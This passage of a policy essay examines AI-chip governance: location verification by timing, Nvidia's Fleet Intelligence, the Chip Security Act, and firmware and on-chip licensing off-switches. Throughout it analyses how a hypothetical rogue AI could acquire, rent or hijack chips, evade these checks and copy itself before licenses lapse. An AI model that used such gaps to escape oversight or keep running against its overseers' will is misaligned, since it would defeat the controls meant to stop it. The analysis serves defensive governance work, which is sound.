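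The time needed is less certain. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years. All three estimates assume that the manufacturer cooperates, because only the manufacturer can sign the firmware.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

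Nvidia has developed something similar. Reuters reported in *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, published in The Standard, that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers would be able to install it as an optional update. According to The Decoder, the software measures the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based ways of finding a location.

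Nvidia now offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence to anyone who runs its data center chips. The customer installs a small program on each machine. The program sends data on the chips' power use, temperature, workload and errors to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view all of its chips on one dashboard. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

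The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", each made up of machines the customer has enrolled as being in the same physical or cloud location. Nvidia's announcement of the general release does not mention any timing check. If the zones rest only on what customers enter, a dishonest customer could enter a false location. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has confirmed it is working on a check based on delays, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's.

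Fleet Intelligence also uses remote attestation. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent collects signed measurements from each chip, and Nvidia's service compares them with the expected values. This works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Customers can add an H100 to the dashboard, but it does not get this check, even though its hardware supports attestation.

The software cannot disable a chip. Nvidia describes its data as "read-only" and says the service cannot modify a chip's configuration or operation, which is consistent with the company's opposition to kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* says the tool may do little against smugglers because installing it is voluntary. Nvidia reportedly plans to require it of cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips. This would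 cover some of the more likely channels for diversion, but only firms that want to keep buying from Nvidia would have to comply.

### A chip at its approved address

Even a compulsory timing check would work only on chips that are switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that nobody can time a chip in a crate or a warehouse, so the method would not detect chips that smugglers divert before delivery. After installation, the holder could cut the power or block the messages. A regulator would notice the missing replies, but the consequences would depend on the law behind the check. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some form of location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that under a timing check a chip would keep working normally even if somebody moved it to another country.

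This could still help against a rogue AI that bought chips through a front company and had people move them somewhere else. The chips would fail the check or stop answering, and investigators would know which chips to look for and who had bought them, but not where the chips were. If the front company left the chips at the declared address, they would pass the check.

Timing checks also fail to detect hijacked and rented chips, because nobody has moved them. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* does not cover the use of cloud chips in permitted countries, which it leaves to other kinds of enforcement. Attestation might catch an intruder who replaced a chip's firmware, but an AI does not need to change the firmware to run a copy of itself. If a rogue AI rented a few H100s from a cloud company in Singapore, the chips would still sign the nonce from a landmark across the city and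 return a valid reply within a couple of milliseconds, just as they did when the previous customer was using them.

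## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters of AI chips to use a reliable method to check that the chips have not gone to a prohibited country. Timing a chip's replies would be one permitted method. The bill would not make any chip stop working. As of December 5, 2026, it is not law, but leaders of both chambers have reportedly agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill.

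### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most capable AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers meet part of the demand. In a 2025 paper for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is a small part of the installed stock, but more than the 100,000 chips a very large training run might need.

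Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

As an indication of the possible scale, Wccftech puts the value of the alleged smuggling in one prosecution, over the Super Micro servers and their replicas, at $2.5 billion.

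Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without moving them. At the hearing, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained about Chinese developers who use chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Chip Security Act would do little about this, since a chip used from abroad is still at its approved address. The Commerce Department has separate new rules on remote access, which Nvidia plans to apply worldwide (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

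### From a Senate bill to the defense bill

The idea came largely from Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill that would have regulators write rules for tracking chips after export and for keeping chips without a proper export license from starting up.

The Chip Security Act included only the tracking part. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version on May 8, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every AI chip before export. Supporters announced the House version on May 15, according to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025). Its backers included Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican.

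The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026. The revision gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days and let exporters comply by means other than location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that pressure from the chip industry explains the longer deadlines. On June 28, Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the House's defense bill. This text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is the best available guide to what the final law might contain.

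The defense bill attracts sponsors of other bills because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate committee's version incorporated a different chip bill in July, the AI Overwatch Act of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That bill would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act instead deals with chips after a lawful export.

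Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott first signaled his support for the chip bills on December 3. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and a third bill on chipmaking equipment. Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, expected the leaders to release the text within days.

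The agreement could still change. In 2025, Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to have a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defense bill. Even if the Chip Security Act stays in the package, both chambers must pass the package and the president must sign it.

### What would count as a chip security mechanism

The June amendment would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to a foreign country. The mechanism has to let officials verify whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that Commerce names. Four kinds of mechanism qualify:

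- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organization Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips and has kept secure control of them, including during repair and disposal
- timing checks from a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

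The amendment uses "attestations" to mean statements made by a company. These are different from remote attestation because the chip doesn't sign them.

Commerce would choose among these methods and could vary its choice by region and by company. It might accept a yearly statement from a large American cloud company with a data center in Ireland but require timing checks from a new reseller in Malaysia. This flexibility makes the law easier to comply with, but it also means the Act could take effect without any timing checks.

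Audits are the weakest of the listed options against a determined smuggler. Rehman, who writes without legal training, points out that the word "periodic" in the amendment does not mean the audits must be unannounced, and that a holder who knows the date can prepare. If a data center has declared 1,000 chips and secretly sold 100 of them, an auditor who arrives unannounced and checks 30 of the declared chips at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. With a week's notice, the holder can borrow 100 chips, or put replicas in the racks if the auditor only reads labels. A timing check would expose the replicas, so the two methods would work better together.

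The rules would cover AI chips for data centers and the computers that contain them. Export law lists these products, including the H100, under codes such as 3A090 and 4A090. The amendment leaves out chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, along with ordinary main processors and network switches. Gaming cards like the ones Nvidia limited for mining would therefore be exempt. The 2025 text had no such exemption, although supporters emphasized that they had only ever meant data center chips, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The duties would fall on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, not on the factories that make them to order.

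### Deadlines, reports and later studies

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for exported chips | Location verification | Any approved mechanism, including audits |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of diversion and tampering | Exporters must file them | Commerce may require them |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
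| Result of the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. If the president signs it at the end of December 2026, Commerce will have until late July 2027 to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, until late September to propose rules, and until the end of the year to finalize them. Rehman notes that Commerce could move faster.

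The extra half year matters because sales are growing quickly. If the world's installed stock kept tripling every year, the chips sold in those six months would add more computing power than the entire stock had when the Act became law. Many of those chips would stay in the United States, where the Act would not apply.

The 2025 text required a licensed exporter to tell Commerce promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The June amendment only permits Commerce to require reports, so the duty might never exist. But if Commerce did create it, exporters could have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs.

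This second trigger is more useful for location checks. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur stopped responding to its landmark, that failure could itself be reportable under the amendment, whereas under the 2025 text the exporter might argue that it was not credible evidence of anything. The trigger would also cover a holder who blocked the landmark's messages.

Both texts also require Commerce to study stronger mechanisms, but the House amendment narrows the study. It omits two subjects listed in the Senate bill, workload verification (checking what a chip is computing) and methods to alter the functions of illegally obtained chips. It keeps a study of ways to prevent tampering, which must estimate what an attacker would have to spend to defeat each method on a large scale. Commerce could also examine other ways to prevent unauthorized use. The first study would be due two years after enactment, and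 Commerce would have up to two more years to act on it, so a stronger requirement might not arrive until the end of 2030.

### Features that disable a chip

The June amendment specifies that it does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means a lock that depends on location, like the one O'Gara and colleagues describe for chips that end up in a prohibited place. The amendment also would not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to a chip.

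Taken literally, this clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to install kill switches. It is not a ban, and a separate clause preserves whatever powers Commerce has under other laws. But an official who tried to require a kill switch under the Act would struggle to persuade a court that Congress had intended it.

The amendment therefore leaves enforcement to officials. A violation of the Act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export control law. Commerce could investigate, penalize the companies involved or refuse them further licenses, but a diverted chip would keep working in the meantime.

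### Old chips and chips in the United States

The requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user within a country. It would not cover chips that are already abroad when the rules take effect, as long as they stay with the same user in the same country.

If a Malaysian company bought eight H100s in 2024 and keeps them in its own data center, the chips need no mechanism. They need one if, after the rules take effect, the company lawfully sells them to another Malaysian company or moves them to Singapore. The law also applies if the company secretly sells them to a smuggler, but a smuggler who is already breaking export law is unlikely to install tracking software. The Act would therefore bring old chips under the rules mostly when their owners are honest.

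Commerce could separately verify the location and ownership of covered chips that companies have exported, and keep a record of them. The amendment sets no date limit on this power, so it might apply to the older chips. But without a mechanism on those chips, Commerce would have to rely on inspectors, sales records and information it demanded from companies.

The amendment exempts chips in the United States from all its requirements, whether companies sold them before or after the Act. This makes sense for a law against smuggling to China, but it leaves out the machines on which American developers train and run many of their models. If a rogue AI kept running on its developer's computers in Virginia, the Act would not cover the chips in those computers.

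### The case for the Act

Huizenga argues that the United States needs safeguards against people who get around export controls to keep its technological advantage. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, wants exporters to tag every chip that leaves the country so that officials can tell where it goes. Both positions depend on the fact that a sale through a front company can look entirely lawful on paper, and a later check gives officials a chance to notice the deception.

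Supporters also argue that tracking could help American companies sell more chips. According to the opening statement of the 2025 text, if officials could detect smuggling, they could relax export controls and approve larger shipments to friendly countries. The June amendment would direct Commerce to recommend such changes to Congress. A government in Southeast Asia that wanted more chips than Washington currently allows might accept tracking in exchange.

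Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology made a similar case in a letter supporting the bill, according to NBC News reporting relayed in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They said the bill would make American chip companies more competitive and close loopholes in export controls. The tracking companies presumably expect to gain business from it.

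Chip industry lobbying groups say the requirements would hold the industry back. Foreign customers might prefer a competitor's chips without tracking. The June amendment would let Commerce waive any requirement if the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if other export powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips that the rules don't cover. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

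### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for US chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster, reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. He summarized their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

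Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests to confirm it. The only source for the claim is therefore Foster, who supports the bill. He also said he had not asked why the company was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

Other evidence supports him on the technical point. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites sources who say Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips and others across its data centers for security. Engineers have run the timing check on H100s.

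Nvidia's decision on November 30, 2026, to require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds outside the United States is stronger evidence than any of these. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and uses communication delays to check whether they are in authorized locations. If that is correct, the delay-based check that Nvidia had been developing is now used on a fairly large scale.

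Timing checks are more fairly criticized as untested than as infeasible. The published trials involved small numbers of chips, and nobody has shown how well a timing check works across hundreds of thousands of chips when some of their owners are trying to deceive it. The amendment also limits what Commerce can demand, because it requires the first mechanisms to use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Commerce could meet that condition with audits alone. The association objected to mandatory tracking, which the June text no longer includes.

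### The security objection

Another worry is that a feature for checking on chips would give attackers a way into them. Nvidia makes this argument against backdoors and kill switches, and Chinese regulators have raised similar suspicions about its chips. A flaw in software that runs on every exported chip could expose many customers at once.

The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies that a timing check is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, because the owner would know about the software and control it. The software would use the same secure channels as Nvidia's existing remote attestation services and, like temperature monitoring, would run separately from the customer's work.

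The reply is persuasive about the check itself, since the chip only has to return a signature to the landmark. Added software can still have bugs, which is why the amendment requires Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. The owner's control of the software is also a limitation, because the owner can turn it off.

The amendment would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which would create a different kind of risk. A stolen copy could be valuable to a foreign intelligence service or to an AI looking for machines to break into. The amendment directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs the later, stronger mechanisms, but that instruction does not mention the record.

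### Foster's plan for operating licenses

The second part of Foster's 2025 plan would have kept chips from starting without a proper export license, so a chip smuggled into China would be useless. TrendForce noted that this would be technically harder than checking chips' locations. Foster thought it was time to begin work on both.

The Senate bill kept a small part of this idea in its study of ways to alter illegally obtained chips. CSIS gives throttling, which slows a chip down, as an example of what Commerce might have required after the study. The June amendment dropped that part of the study and added the language on kill switches, so the Act that Foster cosponsors no longer includes his second proposal.

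In a November 2026 interview described by Newsroom America, Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, and a license would have to be verified before a chip could connect.

A law like that could take computing power away from a person who already has the chip, which the Chip Security Act cannot do. Its effect on a rogue AI would depend on how the AI got its chips. A smuggled chip without a license would be useless to it, but a chip hijacked from a hospital or rented from a cloud company would already have a valid license. To stop that chip, the authorizer would have to know which license not to renew, and the current license would have to expire while the AI was still running.

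## Licenses that expire, added by firmware update

Foster's proposed operating licenses resemble offline licensing, a design that researchers published in early 2024. A chip with this design computes only while it has a valid license, which it can check without a network connection. A firmware update from the manufacturer could add the mechanism to some chips already sold.

### Two reports from January 2024

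In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from some export controls. Three months later, CNAS and RAND published reports ten days apart that both proposed expiring licenses.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, centers on a security module, a small protected processor on the chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required a license, the license was current. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, but could decline if the owner had obtained the chip in violation of export controls or refused a legally required check on its use.

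Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed building this in stages. Chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling could get an early version through a firmware update. Later chips would keep visible traces of any tampering, so occasional inspections would catch it. Eventually the chips would be so hard to tamper with that inspections would matter less.

CNAS says the design does not need a back door, and its later working paper states that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut down chips at will. The authorizer can decline to issue a chip's next license but cannot cancel one the chip already has.

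RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, divided the mechanism into three parts: a license, a meter that measures how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out. O'Gara and colleagues use the same division. The meter could track time, energy, arithmetic or data moved to memory. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for several of these, and that RAND suggested adding logic to cap them at the licensed amount. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter if the chip's holder is hostile.

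RAND's throttle would leave an unlicensed chip with 1 percent of its performance, so a cluster of 10,000 such chips would have the computing power of 100 unthrottled ones. That is far too little to train a frontier model, but it might be enough to run one slowly.

RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, which Intel has since apparently abandoned. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company archived the program's public code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Customers had objected to paying extra to activate circuits already inside processors they had bought, which is little evidence of how well the lock worked.

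A closer precedent is Nvidia's software that lets several virtual machines (simulated computers) share one of its GPUs. According to Nvidia, a virtual machine borrows a license over the network when it starts. Without one, programs that use CUDA, the company's platform for general computing on its chips, slow down after 20 minutes and stop working after 24 hours. This limit applies only to users of that software, whereas a firmware limit would apply to everything the chip does.

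### The April 2024 design

In April 2024, Petrie published a design for the simplest version that manufacturers could deploy quickly. It works in five steps:

1. **Request.** The owner collects the identification numbers of its chips and sends them to the authorizer, through a web portal or even by email. The authorizer can also ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for.
2. **License.** If the authorizer approves, it writes a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's number, the license's own number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work. The authorizer signs the file with its secret key.
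3. **Delivery.** The manufacturer sends the file to the owner from its existing servers.
4. **Check at start-up.** Once the firmware has passed its own signature check, the chip looks for a license in its memory. The license must match the chip's number, have a higher license number than any the chip has used before, state a sensible allowance and carry the authorizer's signature. If no license passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
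5. **Count.** The chip records the license as used and adds the allowance to a meter, which goes down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. Nvidia lists the clock speed of one version of the H100 as 1,125 to 1,755 million cycles a second, so the license would last 6.6 to 10.3 days if the chip ran continuously. If the owner switches the chip off earlier, the unused part is lost.

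Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. Because the chip only has to count, he thought the change was probably simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to distinguish mining from games.

He also recommends that the manufacturer not decide who gets a license, because it might approve a customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal.

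### What the chip must already have

The design needs firmware verification and rollback protection to keep the owner from running firmware without the license check. It also needs secure memory so that the owner can't erase the record of used licenses and reuse one.

The H100 appears to have all three, and some older chips may too. Nvidia says it added firmware revocation, which blocks versions the company no longer trusts, in the generations before the H100.

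The secure memory may be very small. Chips often keep this kind of record in fuses that they can blow but not restore, and Petrie guesses that an AI chip might have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each license used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would run out in under two years with weekly licenses, or in about three months with daily ones. Every restart would also use up a license.

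One solution is to make each license last longer. Another is to tie each license to a nonce, so that the chip does not have to keep a record of old licenses and the owner cannot save up new ones. But the chip then has to reach the authorizer, directly or through its owner, every time it starts.

### How soon, and how secure

Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, so chips could have the mechanism within a year. Two years later, Ansari still classed license-based off-switches as needing research and development. The assessments differ partly because Petrie's is for a cooperative manufacturer writing firmware that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat, while Ansari's covers hardware that would have to withstand hostile holders.

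The weaknesses Petrie lists start with the firmware. Suppose version 6 has a flaw, and version 7 fixes it and raises the rollback counter. A chip still on version 5 will accept version 6, which has a valid signature, so its holder can deliberately install it and use the flaw to avoid the license check. The authorizer could reduce this risk by refusing to renew licenses for chips without the latest fix. CNAS counts this pressure to keep updating as one of the benefits of licensing. Refusing renewal would not work on a chip whose holder had already disabled the check.

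A holder could also interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signals, run programs in a way that avoids the comparison between the meter and the allowance, or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie suggests taking several readings and canceling the rest of the license if they disagree, and tying the comparison to operations that the chip cannot avoid. He says only that the defense of the halting part would depend on how engineers build that part.

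Rohlf (2024), responding to the CNAS and RAND reports, compared their proposals to the copy protection on digital media. He accepted that a firmware version would be cheaper and more flexible than new hardware, but a single software flaw could defeat the license on every chip that had it. Fixing the flaw would also be harder than usual because whoever has the chip may not want it fixed. He thought the mechanism would be valuable in the long run only if an attacker had to do substantial, separate work on each chip.

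Petrie's firmware design falls short of that standard, as Petrie partly concedes. Even a design that met it might not stop a rogue AI that needed only a dozen chips. Petrie recommends independent auditors and a bug bounty, which would pay outsiders to report flaws privately.

CNAS distinguishes three kinds of setting, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. In a minimally adversarial setting, the chip holder spends little on attacks and very much wants to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, the holder will spend a lot but still wants to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, the holder does not care about being discovered. Firmware licenses might be good enough for a large cloud company, which probably belongs in the first group. A rogue AI running on hidden chips would have little reason to fear a fine or the loss of future purchases.

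In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues called research on licensing for AI chips "nascent". They did not know how well existing start-up checks would protect a license, or how to verify licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips. They also warned that even rare false alarms can disrupt a large cluster. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about one failure a month with monthly licenses and one a day with daily ones. One stalled chip can hold up the others in a training run because they constantly exchange results.

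### Getting owners to install it

A chip on the old firmware does not look for a license, so the mechanism reaches only chips whose owners install the update.

Governments could require the update by law. Petrie would check compliance through remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement that its rollback counter has gone up. Because the manufacturer has a record of each chip's public key, the authorizer could list the chips that had not sent such a statement. But the list would not show where those chips were, and a government can directly compel only owners within its jurisdiction.

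The strongest pressure on owners abroad to install the update is probably the risk to their future chip purchases, since Petrie proposes denying easy export approval to owners who refuse. Large data center operators would have a lot to lose because they keep buying new chips, but a company that bought eight H100s and wants no more would lose nothing.

Losing the warranty, another of Petrie's suggestions, would matter less as chips aged, and not at all to a smuggler who never had one.

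Nvidia could also make new drivers or features depend on the new firmware. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* already lists the combinations of firmware and drivers that support confidential computing. It also says that customers who use the confidential computing features with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for H100-generation systems cannot return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. Owners who wanted the newest features would have to accept the license check, but those content with the old driver could keep using it, as some cryptocurrency miners did.

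Cloud customers could add to the pressure to update. A bank that relied on remote attestation could refuse to rent a machine with outdated firmware, so a cloud company that did not update might lose the bank's business. But many customers never check the firmware, and a private data center has no cloud customers.

None of this would affect a holder who kept a chip offline, on old firmware, and needed nothing from Nvidia. The chip would keep working until it broke. Even if owners updated 95 percent of the chips running at the end of 2025, the rest would amount to about 800,000 H100s, enough for 80 clusters of 10,000. These chips might also become more valuable because they would need no license.

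The problem would shrink as newer chips replaced those already sold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts a substantial transition period when much of the world's computing capacity has no hardware controls. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last around three years, or are replaced every two. On that assumption, most of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be out of use by the end of 2028, although a chip that one owner retires may still work for another.

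Authorizers could make the update easier to accept by issuing long, automatic licenses at first. CNAS notes that governments would not have to use the mechanisms as soon as chips had them. In Petrie's design, the allowance is written in each license, so an authorizer could shorten licenses later without another firmware update. Owners might refuse the update because of that possibility.

### How long a refused chip keeps running

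Suppose a group gets control of N chips, and D days later the authorizer finds out and stops renewing their licenses. Each license lasts L days, and the renewal dates are spread evenly. On the day of the refusal some licenses have just begun and others are about to end, so the average chip has L/2 days left. The computation that the group gets is about

N × (D + L/2) chip-days,

where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. With 10,000 chips, a two-week delay and 30-day licenses, the group gets 10,000 × (14 + 15), or 290,000 chip-days. Daily licenses cut this to 145,000.

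Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, on which the H100's rated speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, half its speed on 8-bit numbers. At the 16-bit speed, 290,000 chip-days is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and 145,000 is about half that. Ansari notes that EU law presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and both totals exceed that.

The table gives results for 10,000 chips with licenses of three lengths. The last column shows how an outage at the authorizer would affect honest owners who had no spare licenses.

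| License length | Chip-days left, refusal after 14 days | Chip-days left, refusal after 3 days | Chips stopped by a 3-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 290,000 | 180,000 | 10% |
| 7 days | 175,000 | 65,000 | 43% |
| 1 day | 145,000 | 35,000 | 100% |

Refusing renewal a day sooner saves 10,000 chip-days, while shortening the licenses by a day saves 5,000. Shortening licenses also has diminishing returns. If the authorizer takes two weeks to notice, switching from monthly to weekly licenses saves 115,000 chip-days, but switching from weekly to daily saves only 30,000 more. Noticing a week earlier would save 70,000 for any license length.

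Detection therefore deserves at least as much effort as the license itself. Petrie suggests random inspections, after which the authorizer would stop issuing licenses for any missing chips. A daily location check could reveal a moved chip sooner. But if a rogue AI had hijacked the chips without moving them, neither method would show anything missing, and the delay would last until somebody noticed the intrusion.

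License length matters more if the authorizer wants to stop every chip at once. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a proposed "Compute Pause Button" that would halt very large training runs. The authorizer could refuse new licenses to every chip without working out which ones to stop. If it took a day to decide, chips with monthly licenses would run for another 16 days on average, including that day, and chips with daily licenses for a day and a half. The halt would also stop the work of people using licensed chips for other purposes.

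When only a few chips are involved, the date the last one stops matters more than the total computation, because a rogue AI could use the time until then to copy itself to other machines. After a two-week delay, the last chip could stop 44 days after the takeover with monthly licenses and 15 days after it with daily ones.

### Stockpiles and outages

The formula assumes that each chip has only one license at a time. If an owner saved up extra licenses, their days would add to the total. If each of the 10,000 chips had 30 unused daily licenses, a group refused new licenses after two weeks would get 445,000 chip-days, more than with monthly licenses and no reserve. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that the authorizer require attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing new ones.

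Stockpiling is easier in Petrie's design because his licenses count cycles and have no end date. A license with a fixed end date would be useless after that date, but the chip would need a clock that its holder could not turn back. The servers that license Nvidia's virtual GPUs guard against altered clocks by refusing a license when the customer's clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes. Nvidia warns that this also happens to honest customers, often because one machine failed to adjust for daylight saving time.

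Failures on the authorizer's side can affect many more people. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU License Server Release Notes* describe a fault in a 2019 version of the server software that kept virtual machines from obtaining or renewing licenses. A three-day outage at the authorizer for AI chips would stop a tenth of all licensed chips if licenses were monthly, and more than two-fifths if they were weekly. If all installed AI chips had needed monthly licenses at the end of 2025, such an outage would have stopped the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s.

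A spare three-day license on each of 10,000 chips would keep them running through the outage, but it would also give anyone who took them another 30,000 chip-days of use. The authorizer could limit this by giving longer licenses only to hospitals and others that cannot tolerate interruptions, but their chips would then be the most useful ones for a rogue AI to hijack.

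## Off-switches built into the chip

On a chip with a firmware license, one successful attack on the license check unlocks the whole chip. In September 2025 Petrie published a design that spreads the check over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, instead of leaving it to a single security module, as CNAS had proposed. Petrie's design has not been built, and because it changes the silicon, it could protect only future chips.

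### Inside a security block

Each block contains a random number generator, the authorizer's public key, a circuit that checks signatures and a counter that holds the usage allowance. The block also does a small piece of work that the chip needs, which Petrie calls essential logic. His simplest example is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1.

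Each block is a separate deadman's switch. It generates its own 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authorizer, and needs its own license in return. Its allowance starts at zero at power-on and falls by one with each operation the block performs. The packet switch does not work while the allowance is zero.

A smuggler has to unplug a chip to move it, which erases its allowance. This doesn't hinder a rogue AI that hijacks a running chip over the network.

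The wiring that carries nonces and licenses around the chip does not have to be secure, because a block ignores any license that fails the signature check. The blocks hold only the public key, so they contain no secret for an attacker to extract.

The signature circuit takes up most of the block. Petrie cites a published version with just under 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator can add as few as 70, and he rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent.

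Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block tight once engineers add protection against interference, based on the overhead of such protection in smartcards and payment terminals. But even if the protection quadrupled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2 percent of the chip. Space is probably a smaller obstacle than the work of fitting thousands of blocks into an already crowded layout, which Petrie admits could complicate the design.

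### Why thousands of blocks

In computer security, a defender usually has to close every hole, while an attacker needs to find only one. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because an attacker has to get around every block without damaging the chip.

Suppose each attempt to disable a block succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and otherwise ruins the chip. With 10,000 blocks, an attacker would disable them all on about 1 chip in 22,000 (0.999 to the power of 10,000), ruining the others. Petrie also writes, less strictly, that an attacker would need to disable the majority of the blocks. For 5,000 blocks, the chance is about 1 in 150. He does not estimate how many dead blocks an AI model could tolerate, though that number greatly affects the design's security.

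This calculation assumes that an attacker must defeat each block separately. If the blocks are identical, they share any design flaw. A malformed license that one signature circuit wrongly accepted would work on all 10,000, and the attacker would not have to physically tamper with the chip.

Petrie therefore suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip. One kind replaces the random nonce with a counter, in case someone has rigged the random number generators. Another uses a secret key shared with the authorizer, in case quantum computers become able to forge signatures.

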